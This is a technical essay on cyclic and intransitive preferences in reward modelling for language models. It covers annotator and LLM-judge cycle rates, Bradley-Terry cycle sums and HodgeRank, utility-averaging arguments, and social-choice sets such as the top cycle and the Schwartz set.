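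Suppose each participant has a fixed preference and mislabels a pair 20 percent of the time. A participant's two labels for the same pair then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 68 percent. At that error rate, someone with a perfectly consistent ranking would give cyclic labels for 16 percent of triples. The sample is small, and some participants may have changed their minds, but the calculation shows that a single cyclic triple is weak evidence that a person's preferences are cyclic.

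Asking one person about the same triple many times gives a better test. The person might rank A, B and C consistently on any given day but change the order between days. Their repeated choices can then form a majority cycle, as the choices of Condorcet's three annotators do. But as with three-way majorities, if every choice comes from a consistent ranking, the shares of choices for A over B, B over C and C over A can't add up to more than 2. If the total is reliably higher, changing between consistent rankings can't be the whole explanation.

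### AI judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge to choose between responses, since it costs much less than human annotators. A judge can compare every pair, so cycles in its choices are easy to count. Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on questions with at least three answers. *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2025) used RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives one good response and three worse ones for each prompt. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) used UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several responses each. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025) used a judge to compare many language models' answers to the same instructions.

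| Study | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Violations among sets of three answers | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | | 15.3% |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | Average of several | Prompts with any cycle among four responses | 4.9% |
| | Qwen3-32B (highest) | | 6.7% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | Samples with A over B and B over C, but not A over C | 10.8% |
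| | Llama-3 70B | | 7.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Responses that belong to a cyclic group, including ties | 67.96% |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because each prompt with four responses contains four triples. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25 percent of triples but in 62.5 percent of these prompts. If there are no ties, a prompt with a cycle has one or two cyclic triples, so the average of 4.9 percent of prompts corresponds to between 1.2 and 2.5 percent of triples, well below the rates that Jahan and colleagues found. RewardBench 2 may be easier, since one response to each prompt is clearly meant to win.

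The rates from Tripathi and colleagues may include cases in which the judge preferred A to B and B to C but called A and C equal. Those cases violate transitivity without forming a cycle.

Ties matter even more in the 67.96 percent that Yu and colleagues report. They asked the judge about each pair twice, with the responses in both orders, and recorded a tie if the answer changed. They then drew arrows in both directions between tied responses. If the judge ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, all three count as cyclic. The measure also grows quickly with the number of responses. Seven responses can all belong to one cyclic group even when only 5 of their 35 triples are cycles.

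Judges that produce fewer cycles aren't always more accurate. The three judges that Jahan and colleagues tested agreed with human labels about equally often, 68 to 69 percent of the time, but their cycle rates differed by a factor of three. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B four differently worded instructions. The wording that produced the fewest cycles (2.3 percent) had the lowest accuracy (76.8 percent), and the one that produced the most cycles (6.7 percent) had the highest accuracy (85.7 percent). Consistency alone is no evidence of good judgment, since a judge that always picked the longer response would never produce a cycle.

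In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. Cycles were less common in the choices of models with greater general capability. This trend may not carry over to models that judge responses, because choosing a task for oneself differs from judging someone else's response.

### Are cycles errors?

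Developers who want one score per response have a practical reason to treat cycles as errors, and doing so is most convincing when a question has a correct answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimates that about three quarters of the comparisons in its data are objective. It reports 86 percent agreement on labels that its filter kept and 92 percent on labels that the filter reversed, which suggests that many of the reversed labels were wrong.

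But the developers also say that cycles cluster in the remaining quarter, where questions are subjective or contentious, and they list conflicts between groups of annotators as one cause. The case for correcting labels is weakest for these questions. The agreement figures cover the filtered labels in general, so they don't show whether the cyclic labels were mistakes.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues remove cycles while they train a language model. Their method deletes the fewest arrows needed to break every cycle, then scores each response by its wins minus its losses. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the trained model scored 52.7, compared with 51.2 when they used win rates and kept the cycles. Breaking the cycles by deleting arrows at random gave 51.6, and reversing arrows gave 51.0. These differences are small, especially since each score is the better of two training runs.

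The method can also create a preference that the judge never expressed. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each response has one win and one loss, so their win rates are equal. Deleting the arrow from C to A gives A a score of 1, B a score of 0 and C a score of −1. Deleting either of the other arrows would meet the method's standard equally well but put B or C first.

Yu and colleagues instead rank the responses within a cyclic group by their number of wins, so A, B and C become tied. They then discard the labels that conflict with the new ranking, about a fifth of their data, and train a judge on the rest. Compared with training on all the labels, this reduced their measure of the judge's intransitivity from 64.28 to 50.50 percent, but raised its agreement with human preferences by only 0.6 percentage points.

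*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that inconsistent choices can come from a mixture of consistent rankings, as in Condorcet's example. The researchers repeatedly asked seven language models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and they varied the wording and the order of the options.

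Their test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, this condition requires it to choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. The Bradley-Terry model always meets the condition. Shares of 70 percent for A over B, 70 percent for B over C and 60 percent for A over C violate it, although the majorities still rank A first and C last. The test can therefore rule out a Bradley-Terry reward without finding a majority cycle.

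Chawla and colleagues found more violations than chance would explain for every model and task, even when the wording and order were fixed. They also fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

The mixture doesn't explain all the violations. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, it produced only one ranking, although the test had found violations there too. A second ranking also doesn't always represent a second set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in another, which looks like confusion about a fact.

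Human votes on the moral dilemmas fit the idea of several value systems better. The largest component, with 59 percent of the weight, favoured saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26 percent, favoured doctors and executives, and a third had 15 percent. But such disagreement need not produce a majority cycle. If 59 percent of people shared exactly the same ranking, they would decide every comparison, so the majority relation would be their ranking.

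## When a scalar reward can represent a group's preferences

A majority cycle rules out some kinds of agreement between a reward and a group's preferences, but not all of them. Three standards are worth keeping apart:

- The majority standard: in every pair, the response that the majority prefers has the higher reward.
- The share standard: the rewards reproduce every preference share through the Bradley-Terry formula.
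- The winner standard: the response with the highest reward is an acceptable choice for the group.

If there are no ties, a reward that meets the share standard also meets the majority standard, because the logistic function exceeds 50 percent exactly when the reward gap is positive. A reward that meets the majority standard gives the Condorcet winner the highest reward, so it also meets the winner standard. The reverse doesn't hold in either case.

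### Agreeing with every majority

Liu and colleagues define a reward as capturing a group's preferences if r(y) > r(y′) whenever a majority prefers y to y′. The definition doesn't tie the size of the reward gap to the size of the majority, so it applies to any scalar reward, not only Bradley-Terry rewards. They prove that, without ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majority relation has no cycle.

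Half of the proof is to show that a scalar reward cannot represent a majority cycle. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the reward would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. The same argument applies to longer cycles.

The other half of the proof builds a ranking by adding responses to a line one at a time. Each new response goes just before the first one it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Since there are no ties, any response directly ahead of it must beat it, so every response in the line beats the next. If a response also beat one further up the line, the chain of wins from the upper response down to the lower one, plus the win back up, would form a cycle. So if there are no cycles, every response beats all those behind it, and any numbers that decrease along the line will serve as rewards.

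The result still holds when there are ties, because under this definition a tied pair places no condition on the rewards. But checking only triples can then miss a longer cycle, as with the four rotated rankings earlier, so finding no cycle among triples doesn't guarantee that a reward exists. If the definition also required tied responses to have equal rewards, there might be no valid reward even without a cycle. For example, if A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, the ties would force A and C to have the same reward, but A's would have to be higher.

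No reward meets the majority standard in the five-response example, but some come close. A reward that ranks the responses A, B, C, D, E agrees with nine of the ten majorities and is wrong only about C and A. The theorem doesn't distinguish this case from a population with many majority cycles.

### Reproducing every share

In the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds are reward gaps, so the rewards cancel when we add the log-odds around a closed chain:

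(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

This total is the cycle sum. In Condorcet's profile, two thirds of annotators prefer each response to the next, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 2. Adding the log-odds for the three comparisons gives a cycle sum of 3 ln 2, or about 2.08. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses the same calculation to show that no scalar reward can reproduce these shares.

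*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that zero cycle sums are also sufficient for a Bradley-Terry reward to fit all the shares exactly, provided that comparisons link all the responses and no share is 0 or 100 percent. Any response can serve as the reference, with a reward of 0. The reward of each other response is the sum of the log-odds along a path of comparisons from it to the reference. Any two paths give the same total, because going out along one and back along the other makes a closed chain, which sums to zero. The rewards are unique, apart from a constant added to all of them.

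*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares the condition to currency exchange. A single list of prices can explain all the exchange rates only if nobody can profit by trading around a loop. If every pair of currencies can be traded directly, checking loops of three is enough. If some pairs can't, a longer loop can yield a profit even when no loop of three does. The same is true of responses when some pairs haven't been compared.

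A majority cycle always has a positive cycle sum, since every step adds a positive amount. But cycle sums can also be non-zero when the majorities are transitive. In the five-response example, 51 percent prefer A to D, 95 percent prefer D to E and 55 percent prefer A to E. Any rewards in the order A, D, E meet the majority standard for these three. Their cycle sum, however, is

ln(153/147) + ln(285/15) + ln(135/165),

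or about 2.78, which is larger than the sum for the majority cycle among A, B and C. If the first two shares came from a Bradley-Terry reward, 95 percent of annotators would prefer A to E.

The mismatch arises because a preference share measures how many people prefer a response, not how much better they think it is. E is a clumsier version of D, so nearly everyone prefers D, even if they care very little. A is a different kind of answer, and people divide almost evenly over whether they like that kind. The Bradley-Terry model places all responses on one scale, where near-unanimity requires a large gap. If D is far above E, any response close to D must also be far above E.

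### Between majorities and exact shares

Statisticians have defined several conditions that are stronger than transitive majorities but weaker than the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer X to Y and 80 percent prefer Y to Z. The table uses the definitions in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) to show how many must then prefer X to Z under each condition.

| Condition | Share that must prefer X to Z |
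|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 60% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 80% |
| Bradley-Terry model | Exactly 6/7, about 86% |

If annotators have compared every pair and there are no ties, weak stochastic transitivity is equivalent to the majority standard. The shares for A, D and E in the five-response example also meet the moderate condition, because 55 percent is more than 51 percent. They fail the strong condition, which requires at least 95 percent to prefer A to E.

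Failing the strong condition is worse than failing to fit Bradley-Terry, because changing the formula doesn't help. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic function to turn a reward gap into a share, while Thurstone's model uses the normal distribution. But in every model of this type, a response with a higher score does better against every third response, as *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes. A majority prefers A to D, so A needs a higher score, yet D does much better than A against E. Chawla and colleagues found violations of strong stochastic transitivity in language models' choices, which therefore rule out this whole family of scores.

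Shares of 70 percent for X over Y, 70 percent for Y over Z and 80 percent for X over Z are less troublesome. They meet the strong condition. The Bradley-Terry model can't fit them exactly, because it would require about 84 percent for X over Z, but a different function relating rewards to shares could fit all three. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of transitive shares that Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models fit poorly. It also shows that, as the data grow, the error in the estimated shares can shrink just as fast without those models' formulas, although the best estimates are harder to compute.

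### The part that no reward can express

A reward can usually express part of the shares even when they fail the share standard. Jiang and colleagues' HodgeRank method splits the log-odds into differences between scores and a remainder that circulates around cycles without favouring any response overall.

For three responses with equal weight on each pair, the calculation subtracts one third of the cycle sum from each log-odds in the cycle. In the earlier population, 65 percent prefer A to B, 75 percent prefer B to C and 60 percent prefer C to A. The cycle sum is about 2.12, so the circulating part is 0.71 at each step.

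| Pair | Log-odds | Circulating part | Score part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.62 | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| B over C | 1.10 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| C over A | 0.41 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

The score part sums to zero, so rewards of 0.39 for B, 0.30 for A and 0 for C can reproduce it. B's reward is slightly higher than A's, although 65 percent of people prefer A to B. In Condorcet's profile, subtracting ln 2 from each log-odds leaves zero, so all three responses have the same score.

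These scores fit the log-odds with the smallest possible sum of squared errors. The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original log-odds, so the circulating part's share of that total measures how much of the pattern the scores miss. That share is 86 percent in the table and 100 percent in Condorcet's profile. Jiang and colleagues use this measure as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

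When there are many responses, the location of the circulation also matters. Jiang and colleagues imagine food lovers who nearly all prefer caviar, foie gras and truffles to hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, but whose preferences form cycles within each group. A score can reliably rank the two groups but not the dishes within them. A reward model could likewise separate good responses from bad ones while its order among the best few meant little. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model toward those top responses, where the ranking is least reliable.

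### Circulation without disagreement

A large circulating part may look like proof that people want different things, but Xing shows that it can appear even when everyone shares one reward. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing y over y′ are

η + β × (R(y) − R(y′)).

R is the reward that people would assign after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β represents how much attention they give to the difference between the two responses, and η is a default lean, such as a habit of choosing the first response shown. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, then β × R is a Bradley-Terry reward and every cycle sum is zero. If attention varies from pair to pair, the cycle sums are generally not zero.

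Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. B and C could be drafts of the same answer, so C's mistake is easy to see when the two are compared. A has a different structure that makes its advantages hard to see. If β is 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2 for B and C, then 60 percent choose A over B, 60 percent choose A over C and 88 percent choose B over C.

Every majority picks the better response, but the cycle sum is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Subtracting a third of that sum from each step puts B above A by 0.27. Xing finds that a Bradley-Terry fit to these shares also ranks B first. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that such scores can give the wrong order even when preferences are transitive.

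Uneven attention can't produce a majority cycle by itself, because the majority still favours the better response in any pair that gets some attention. Default leans can, because a strong enough lean reverses the majority's choice in any pair. They can also distort the reward without showing up in the cycle sums. If everyone leans toward concise answers by a consistent amount, all the cycle sums may be zero, and the fitted reward includes a bonus for conciseness.

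Xing also looked for circulation in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. The circulating part made up 4.2 percent of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 percent in simulations where the Bradley-Terry model was true. Fewer than 1 percent of the simulations reached the observed level. A single score per chatbot therefore doesn't fit the votes exactly, but using one loses only about 0.003 bits of information per vote.

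No individual cycle stood out, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Because the votes combine many prompts and people, the test can't distinguish uneven attention from real disagreement.

### Does a reward need to follow the majority?

Someone who cares about how much people benefit from a response can object that majorities are the wrong target in the first place. The argument has four steps:

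1. Preferences have strengths as well as directions. Each response has a utility for each annotator, a number for how much it is worth to them, and we can compare these numbers between people.
2. The best response for the group is the one with the highest average utility.
3. Averages are numbers, so they always rank the responses without a cycle.
4. A majority cycle therefore doesn't show that there is no best response, and a reward that disagrees with a majority may be right.

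Condorcet's three annotators could have these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Annotator 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The majorities still form a cycle, but A has by far the highest average. Two of the three annotators prefer C to A, and the argument implies that the group should have A anyway.

Majorities and averages can also conflict when there are only two responses. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70 percent of people mildly prefer the first response, by a utility gap of 1, and the other 30 percent strongly prefer the second, by a gap of, say, 10. The second response is then better by 2.3 on average. Yet about 51 percent of the labels favour the first, so a Bradley-Terry reward ranks it higher, and would still do so however strong the minority's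 preference was.

The third step is arithmetic, but the first two are open to dispute. Step 1 needs a common unit for different people's utilities, and choices between pairs don't provide one. For step 2, Aouad and colleagues rely on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 in support of adding up utilities. Other rules, such as Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities together, give weight to equality. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare favours the first. Nash welfare still can't reproduce a majority cycle, because it also gives each response a single number.

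The objection does defeat the common inference from majority cycles to the claim that reward models fail to capture human preferences. Liu and colleagues make this inference, which assumes that representing a group means agreeing with its majorities. Anyone who thinks it means maximising average utility can accept the theorem but still reject their conclusion.

### What pairwise shares leave out

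However, developers observe labels, not utilities, and populations with different best responses can produce the same labels. Suppose annotator 2 has the strong preference instead, giving B a utility of 10, while annotator 1 gives A only 3. B now has the highest average utility, but all three rankings are unchanged, so the labels are too.

These annotators always choose the response they prefer. Real annotators are less consistent, but they choose more reliably when they care more, so their choices carry information about how strongly they prefer a response. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that pooling the labels can destroy this information. The paper assumes that each annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with rewards that differ between annotators. The first two rows of the table follow its example, with rounded numbers. The third is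 a variation in which a different response is better.

| Population | Share choosing Y over X | Average advantage of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone values Y 0.69 more than X | 2/3 | 0.69 |
| Half value Y 6.91 more; half value X 0.69 more | 2/3 | 3.11 |
| Three quarters value Y 2.08 more; one quarter value X 10 more | 2/3 | −0.94 |

No method can identify the population from the share, even with unlimited labels. Procaccia and colleagues prove that for any method, some population makes the error in the estimated average arbitrarily large.

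Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the function that turns utility gaps into choices. If the chance of choosing Y rose in proportion to the gap, the average gap could be calculated from the share of pooled labels favoring Y. But the logistic function flattens as the gap grows. Someone whose utility for Y is 7 higher than for X already chooses Y 99.9 percent of the time, so doubling the gap would hardly change their labels.

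Aouad and colleagues prove that the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that each way of departing from the average utilities is as common as its mirror image. They also ran a test on simulated personas based on real users, without assuming symmetry. A reward model trained to match the majority's choice in each pair ranked responses differently from average utility 8 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a standard reward model.

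This defence doesn't work when there is a majority cycle. Average utilities can't form a cycle, so at least one of the majorities must fail to match average utility, but we can't tell which one from the labels.

Uneven attention adds to the difficulty. Xing shows that if both the default leans and the attention levels are unknown, any set of rewards can explain any set of shares. An even split might mean that two responses are equally good, or that one is much better but few annotators notice.

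Better data could narrow the possibilities. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, collecting two comparisons from each annotator instead of one is enough to identify the different types of annotator. Response times may also help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so their response times gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. Judging angles is much simpler than judging text, but Xing notes that annotation platforms usually already record response times.

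### Settling for an acceptable winner

The winner standard is much easier to meet, because a scalar reward can put any response on top. The harder part is deciding which responses are acceptable. A Condorcet winner is a natural choice when there is one. Otherwise, one option from social choice theory is the top cycle, the smallest non-empty set in which every member beats every response outside the set. In the five-response example, the top cycle contains A, B and C, so a reward that ranks the responses A, B, C, D, E meets the standard even though it places A above C and the majority prefers C.

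Giving the winning response the highest reward is enough only when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak. Otherwise the rewards of the other responses matter too.

The standard also provides no reason to rank A above B and C, since the annotators' preferences are symmetric across the three. A reward could give them equal scores, but the Bradley-Terry model would then predict an even split on each pair, whereas two thirds of the annotators agree on which of the two is better.

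## The top cycle and the Schwartz set

The top cycle gives the winner standard a set of acceptable responses even when there is no Condorcet winner. It has two equivalent definitions, one based on sets of responses and the other on chains of majority wins.

### The smallest dominating set

A non-empty set of responses is dominating if each member beats every response outside the set by majority. The five-response example has three dominating sets: {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D} and the full set, which qualifies because no response lies outside it. {A} is not dominating because C beats A. The top cycle is the smallest dominating set, which here is {A, B, C}.

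There is always exactly one smallest dominating set, because for any two dominating sets, one contains the other. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein prove this by contradiction in *The Computational Complexity of Choice Sets*. Suppose X and Y are dominating sets, X has a member x that Y lacks, and Y has a member y that X lacks. Then x beats y, because x is in X and y is not, and y beats x, because y is in Y and x is not. Two responses can't beat each other, so one set must contain the other.

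A Condorcet winner is a dominating set by itself, so it is the whole top cycle. Conversely, if the top cycle has only one member, that member beats everything else and is a Condorcet winner. In a tournament, the top cycle never has exactly two members, because one of them would beat the other and everything outside the set, which would make it a Condorcet winner and the only member.

### Chains of majority wins

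The second definition uses chains of majority wins. One response reaches another if such a chain leads from the first to the second. In the five-response example, B reaches A because B beats C and C beats A. In a tournament, the top cycle consists of the responses that reach every other response.

Each member of the top cycle reaches every other response. To prove this for any response z, we can take the set S containing z and every response that reaches it. Any response that beats a member of S also reaches z, so it is in S too. Since there are no ties, every member of S must then beat every response outside S, which makes S a dominating set. The top cycle lies inside every dominating set, so all its members reach z.

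An outsider, however, can't reach any member. A chain from an outsider to a member would need a step where an outsider beats a member, but every member beats every outsider.

By the second definition, a response belongs to the top cycle if it has at least one chain of majority wins to each other response, however long the chain and however narrow the majorities. The top cycle can therefore include weaker responses than the first definition suggests.

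### Finding the top cycle

The usual algorithm looks for strongly connected components, which are the largest groups in which every response reaches every other. (The same idea, applied to individual labels, determines whether Bradley-Terry rewards stay finite.) In a tournament, Suksompong (2024), in *Tournaments in COMSOC*, finds all the components and outputs the one that beats the rest. Kosaraju's algorithm does this for the five-response example as follows:

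1. Start at A and follow the arrows to unvisited responses: A to B, B to C, C to D, D to E. E beats nothing, so go back the way you came. The responses finish in the order E, D, C, B, A.
2. Start again from A, which finished last, and follow the arrows backwards. C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B. Neither D nor E beats any of the three, so {A, B, C} is a component.
3. Repeat with the remaining responses. E doesn't beat D, so D and E are separate components.

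In a tournament, the first component the backward search finds is the top cycle, so we could have stopped after the second step. The running time, like the number of pairs, grows with the square of the number of responses.

Brandt and colleagues give another method that starts with the responses that have the most wins. These must be in the top cycle, because each member beats all the outsiders, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders. The method then adds any response that beats a response already in the set, until no more can be added. In the example, A, B and C have three wins each, D has one and E has none. Neither D nor E beats A, B or C, so the method stops at {A, B, C}.

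### Ties and the Schwartz set

A tie isn't a win, so a set can't be dominating if one of its members ties with an outsider. Suppose there are three responses, where A beats B and C ties with both. The set {A} isn't dominating, because A doesn't beat C, and {A, C} isn't dominating, because C doesn't beat B. The top cycle is {A, B, C}. The chain definition gives the same answer only if it allows tied steps, so that B can reach A through C.

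Including B seems odd, since it has one loss and no wins, and the Schwartz set leaves it out. A non-empty set is unbeaten if no outsider beats any of its members, and minimal if it also contains no smaller unbeaten set. The Schwartz set is the union of all the minimal unbeaten sets. Here {A} and {C} are minimal unbeaten sets. Any unbeaten set that contains B must also contain A, so it isn't minimal. The Schwartz set is therefore {A, C}.

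Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein also prove that a response belongs to the Schwartz set exactly when it can reach, through a chain of wins with no ties, every response that can reach it the same way. A reaches B but B can't reach A, so B is not in the set. C is in the set because no response reaches it.

Without ties, every unbeaten set is dominating, so the Schwartz set equals the top cycle. With ties, the Schwartz set is a subset of the top cycle and can be much smaller. If A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C, the top cycle contains all three, but the Schwartz set is {A}, even though A isn't a Condorcet winner.

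We still have a good reason to keep B in the first example, because the three responses would form a majority cycle if closer comparisons broke the ties in favour of B over C and C over A. Brandt and colleagues point out that the top cycle contains every response that could be in it once the ties are broken in some way. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2021) leaves the Schwartz set out of its analysis because the set violates some mild conditions on consistency and resistance to strategic voting.

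### Good, Smith and Schwartz

Several people defined the top cycle independently. Good (1971), in *A Note on Condorcet Sets*, defined it for political platforms, called it the Condorcet set, and credited C. J. Goetz with suggesting the idea. Good proved that the set is unique. The proof that it always exists has a gap, although the result is true. The proof removes platforms one at a time, each time choosing one that beats none of the others left. No such platform exists when every platform in one three-way cycle beats every platform in another, a case Good had drawn two theorems earlier.

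In 1973 John Smith proposed that a voting rule should rank all members of a dominating set above all outsiders. In 1977 Peter Fishburn singled out the smallest such set, which Smith had not done, and named the principle after Smith. Thomas Schwartz proposed the Schwartz set in the early 1970s. In a 1986 book, he called the top cycle GETCHA and the Schwartz set GOCHA.

Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call a training method Smith consistent if the resulting model gives only responses from the top cycle. Like Liu and colleagues, they assume there are no ties, but a pair that nobody has compared has no winner, just like a tied pair.

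### Missing comparisons

One way to handle a missing comparison is to treat it as a tie. The top cycle then stays the same or grows, because deleting an arrow can stop a set from being dominating but can't make a new set dominating. The Schwartz set can grow or shrink. The table shows what happens in the five-response example when some comparisons are missing.

| Missing comparisons | Top cycle | Schwartz set |
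|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| A with D | A, B, C, D | A, B, C |
| A with E | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C |
| D with each of A, B and C | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| A with C | A, B, C | A |

If nobody compares A with E, the top cycle includes E, even though 95 percent of annotators prefer D to E. The Schwartz set can have the opposite problem and be too small. If nobody compares A with C, the set contains only A, because the one comparison A would have lost is missing.

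When most comparisons are missing, the top cycle excludes almost no responses. A set of k responses out of n can be dominating only if annotators have compared each member with each outsider. That takes k(n − k) comparisons, which is at least n − 1 unless the set contains everything. With 100 responses and fewer than 99 comparisons, the top cycle contains all 100, whatever the results. Even if annotators compare a random 90 percent of the 4,950 pairs, the chance that any smaller group has been fully compared with the rest is only about 0.3 percent, so the top cycle still almost always contains everything.

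The Schwartz set is smaller than the top cycle on sparse data, but often for a bad reason. If annotators compare the 100 responses in 50 separate pairs, the Schwartz set contains all 50 winners, including any bad response that was paired with a worse one. It also includes any response that nobody has compared with anything, because nothing has beaten it.

Showing that a response is in the top cycle takes far less data. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* proves that n − 1 comparisons can establish this for any member, regardless of how the others turn out. For A, four of the ten comparisons are enough: A beats B, B beats C, A beats D and A beats E. Ruling out D takes six, because A, B and C must each beat both D and E.

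Developers can find a response in the top cycle with n − 1 comparisons, without choosing the comparisons in advance. They compare two responses, keep the winner, compare it with the next response, and continue to the end of the list. Every discarded response lost either to the final winner or to a response that itself lost later. A chain of wins therefore leads from the final winner to every other response, so the final winner is in the top cycle. Brandt and colleagues describe committees that vote on amendments this way.

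The order of the comparisons can decide which member wins. In the five-response example, C wins if the order is A, B, C, D, E, but A wins if it is B, C, A, D, E.

### How one label can change the top cycle

A wrong arrow can change the top cycle as much as a missing one. A beats D by 153 to 147, so if four of A's supporters had chosen D, the arrow would point the other way. D would then reach B and C through A and join the top cycle. If only three annotators had labelled the pair and split two to one, changing a single label could reverse the arrow. If C's win over A were reversed instead, A would beat every other alternative and the top cycle would shrink to {A}.

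Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong introduced the margin of victory in 2020 to measure how easily the result could change. It is the smallest number of arrows that must be reversed to remove a winner or let in a loser. In the five-response example, reversing one arrow is enough to move any given response into or out of the top cycle.

In a large set, one label can expand the top cycle from a single response to the whole set. If the population's majorities rank 100 responses from best to worst without a cycle, the top cycle contains only the best one. If a single label then puts the worst response above the best, the top cycle contains all 100, because the worst now reaches the others through the best. If each pair has one label and each label independently goes against the majority 5 percent of the time, the top cycle contains all 100 responses about 99 percent of the time.

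Brandt and colleagues note that when coin flips decide the direction of each arrow, the top cycle of a large tournament almost always contains every alternative. They expect it to be much smaller for real electorates, which usually have a Condorcet winner. For preference labels, a Condorcet winner requires both a population with a clear favourite and enough people labelling each pair.

One way to allow for narrow majorities is to count a win only when the preference share reaches some threshold. According to Good, the definition still works with a higher threshold, though the set can only stay the same or grow. In the five-response example, a threshold of 52 percent adds D to the top cycle, and a threshold of 60 percent adds E as well. Raising the threshold reduces the risk of wrongly excluding a response, but a larger top cycle is less useful for choosing one.

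### A response that everyone likes less

The main objection to the top cycle is that it can include a response even when every annotator prefers the same alternative to it. Suppose three annotators rank responses a, b, c and d as follows.

| Annotator | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 2 | d, a, b, c |
| 3 | b, c, d, a |

A majority prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a. The four responses form a cycle, so all of them are in the top cycle, including c, even though all three annotators prefer b to c. Economists say that b Pareto-dominates c.

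A developer who compares responses one at a time and keeps the winner could therefore end up with a response that everyone likes less than the one the developer started with. Starting with b, the developer replaces it with a, then a with d, then d with c, and a majority supports each change.

Brandt and Lederer call this the top cycle's main disadvantage, but they think it is tolerable because it should rarely happen. Unanimous preferences become less likely as the number of voters grows, and most elections have a Condorcet winner. The first reason doesn't apply to small panels of annotators. Three people who rank responses at random will all agree on about a quarter of the pairs. In a large population, the objection remains strong if 99 percent of people prefer b to c, even though b then doesn't Pareto-dominate c.

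Another option is to remove every Pareto-dominated response first and then find the top cycle of the rest. In this example, that leaves a, b and d. Brandt and Lederer, who measure margins in votes, point out that majority margins alone aren't enough to do this. A margin of three could come from three people who agree or from 303 people who split 153 to 150. A preference share of 100 percent does show that a preference is unanimous.

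Most datasets, however, only let us estimate the shares. If each pair has one label, every estimated share is 0 or 100 percent, so every loss looks unanimous. The rule would then remove every response in a cycle of such labels.

### The case against a smaller set

Narrower rules, such as the uncovered set, exclude c. Defenders of the top cycle reply that any such rule violates a plausible principle of consistent choice, which Georges Bordes formulated in 1976. Suppose y is acceptable when all responses are available, and x is acceptable in some smaller set that includes y. Then x should also be acceptable when all responses are available.

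If we choose between two responses by majority, accepting b commits us to accepting c:

1. The majority prefers a to b, so a is acceptable when only those two are available. Since b is acceptable among all four, a must be too.
2. The majority prefers d to a, so d must also be acceptable.
3. The majority prefers c to d, so c must also be acceptable.

The same reasoning works from any starting point in the cycle, so the top cycle is the smallest set that fits both majority choice and Bordes's principle. Excluding c requires rejecting the principle at some step, perhaps by accepting d but not c even though the majority prefers c to d. Rejecting it seems reasonable, since everyone's preference for b over c is a stronger consideration than a chain of two-to-one votes. The argument therefore doesn't show that we should keep c.

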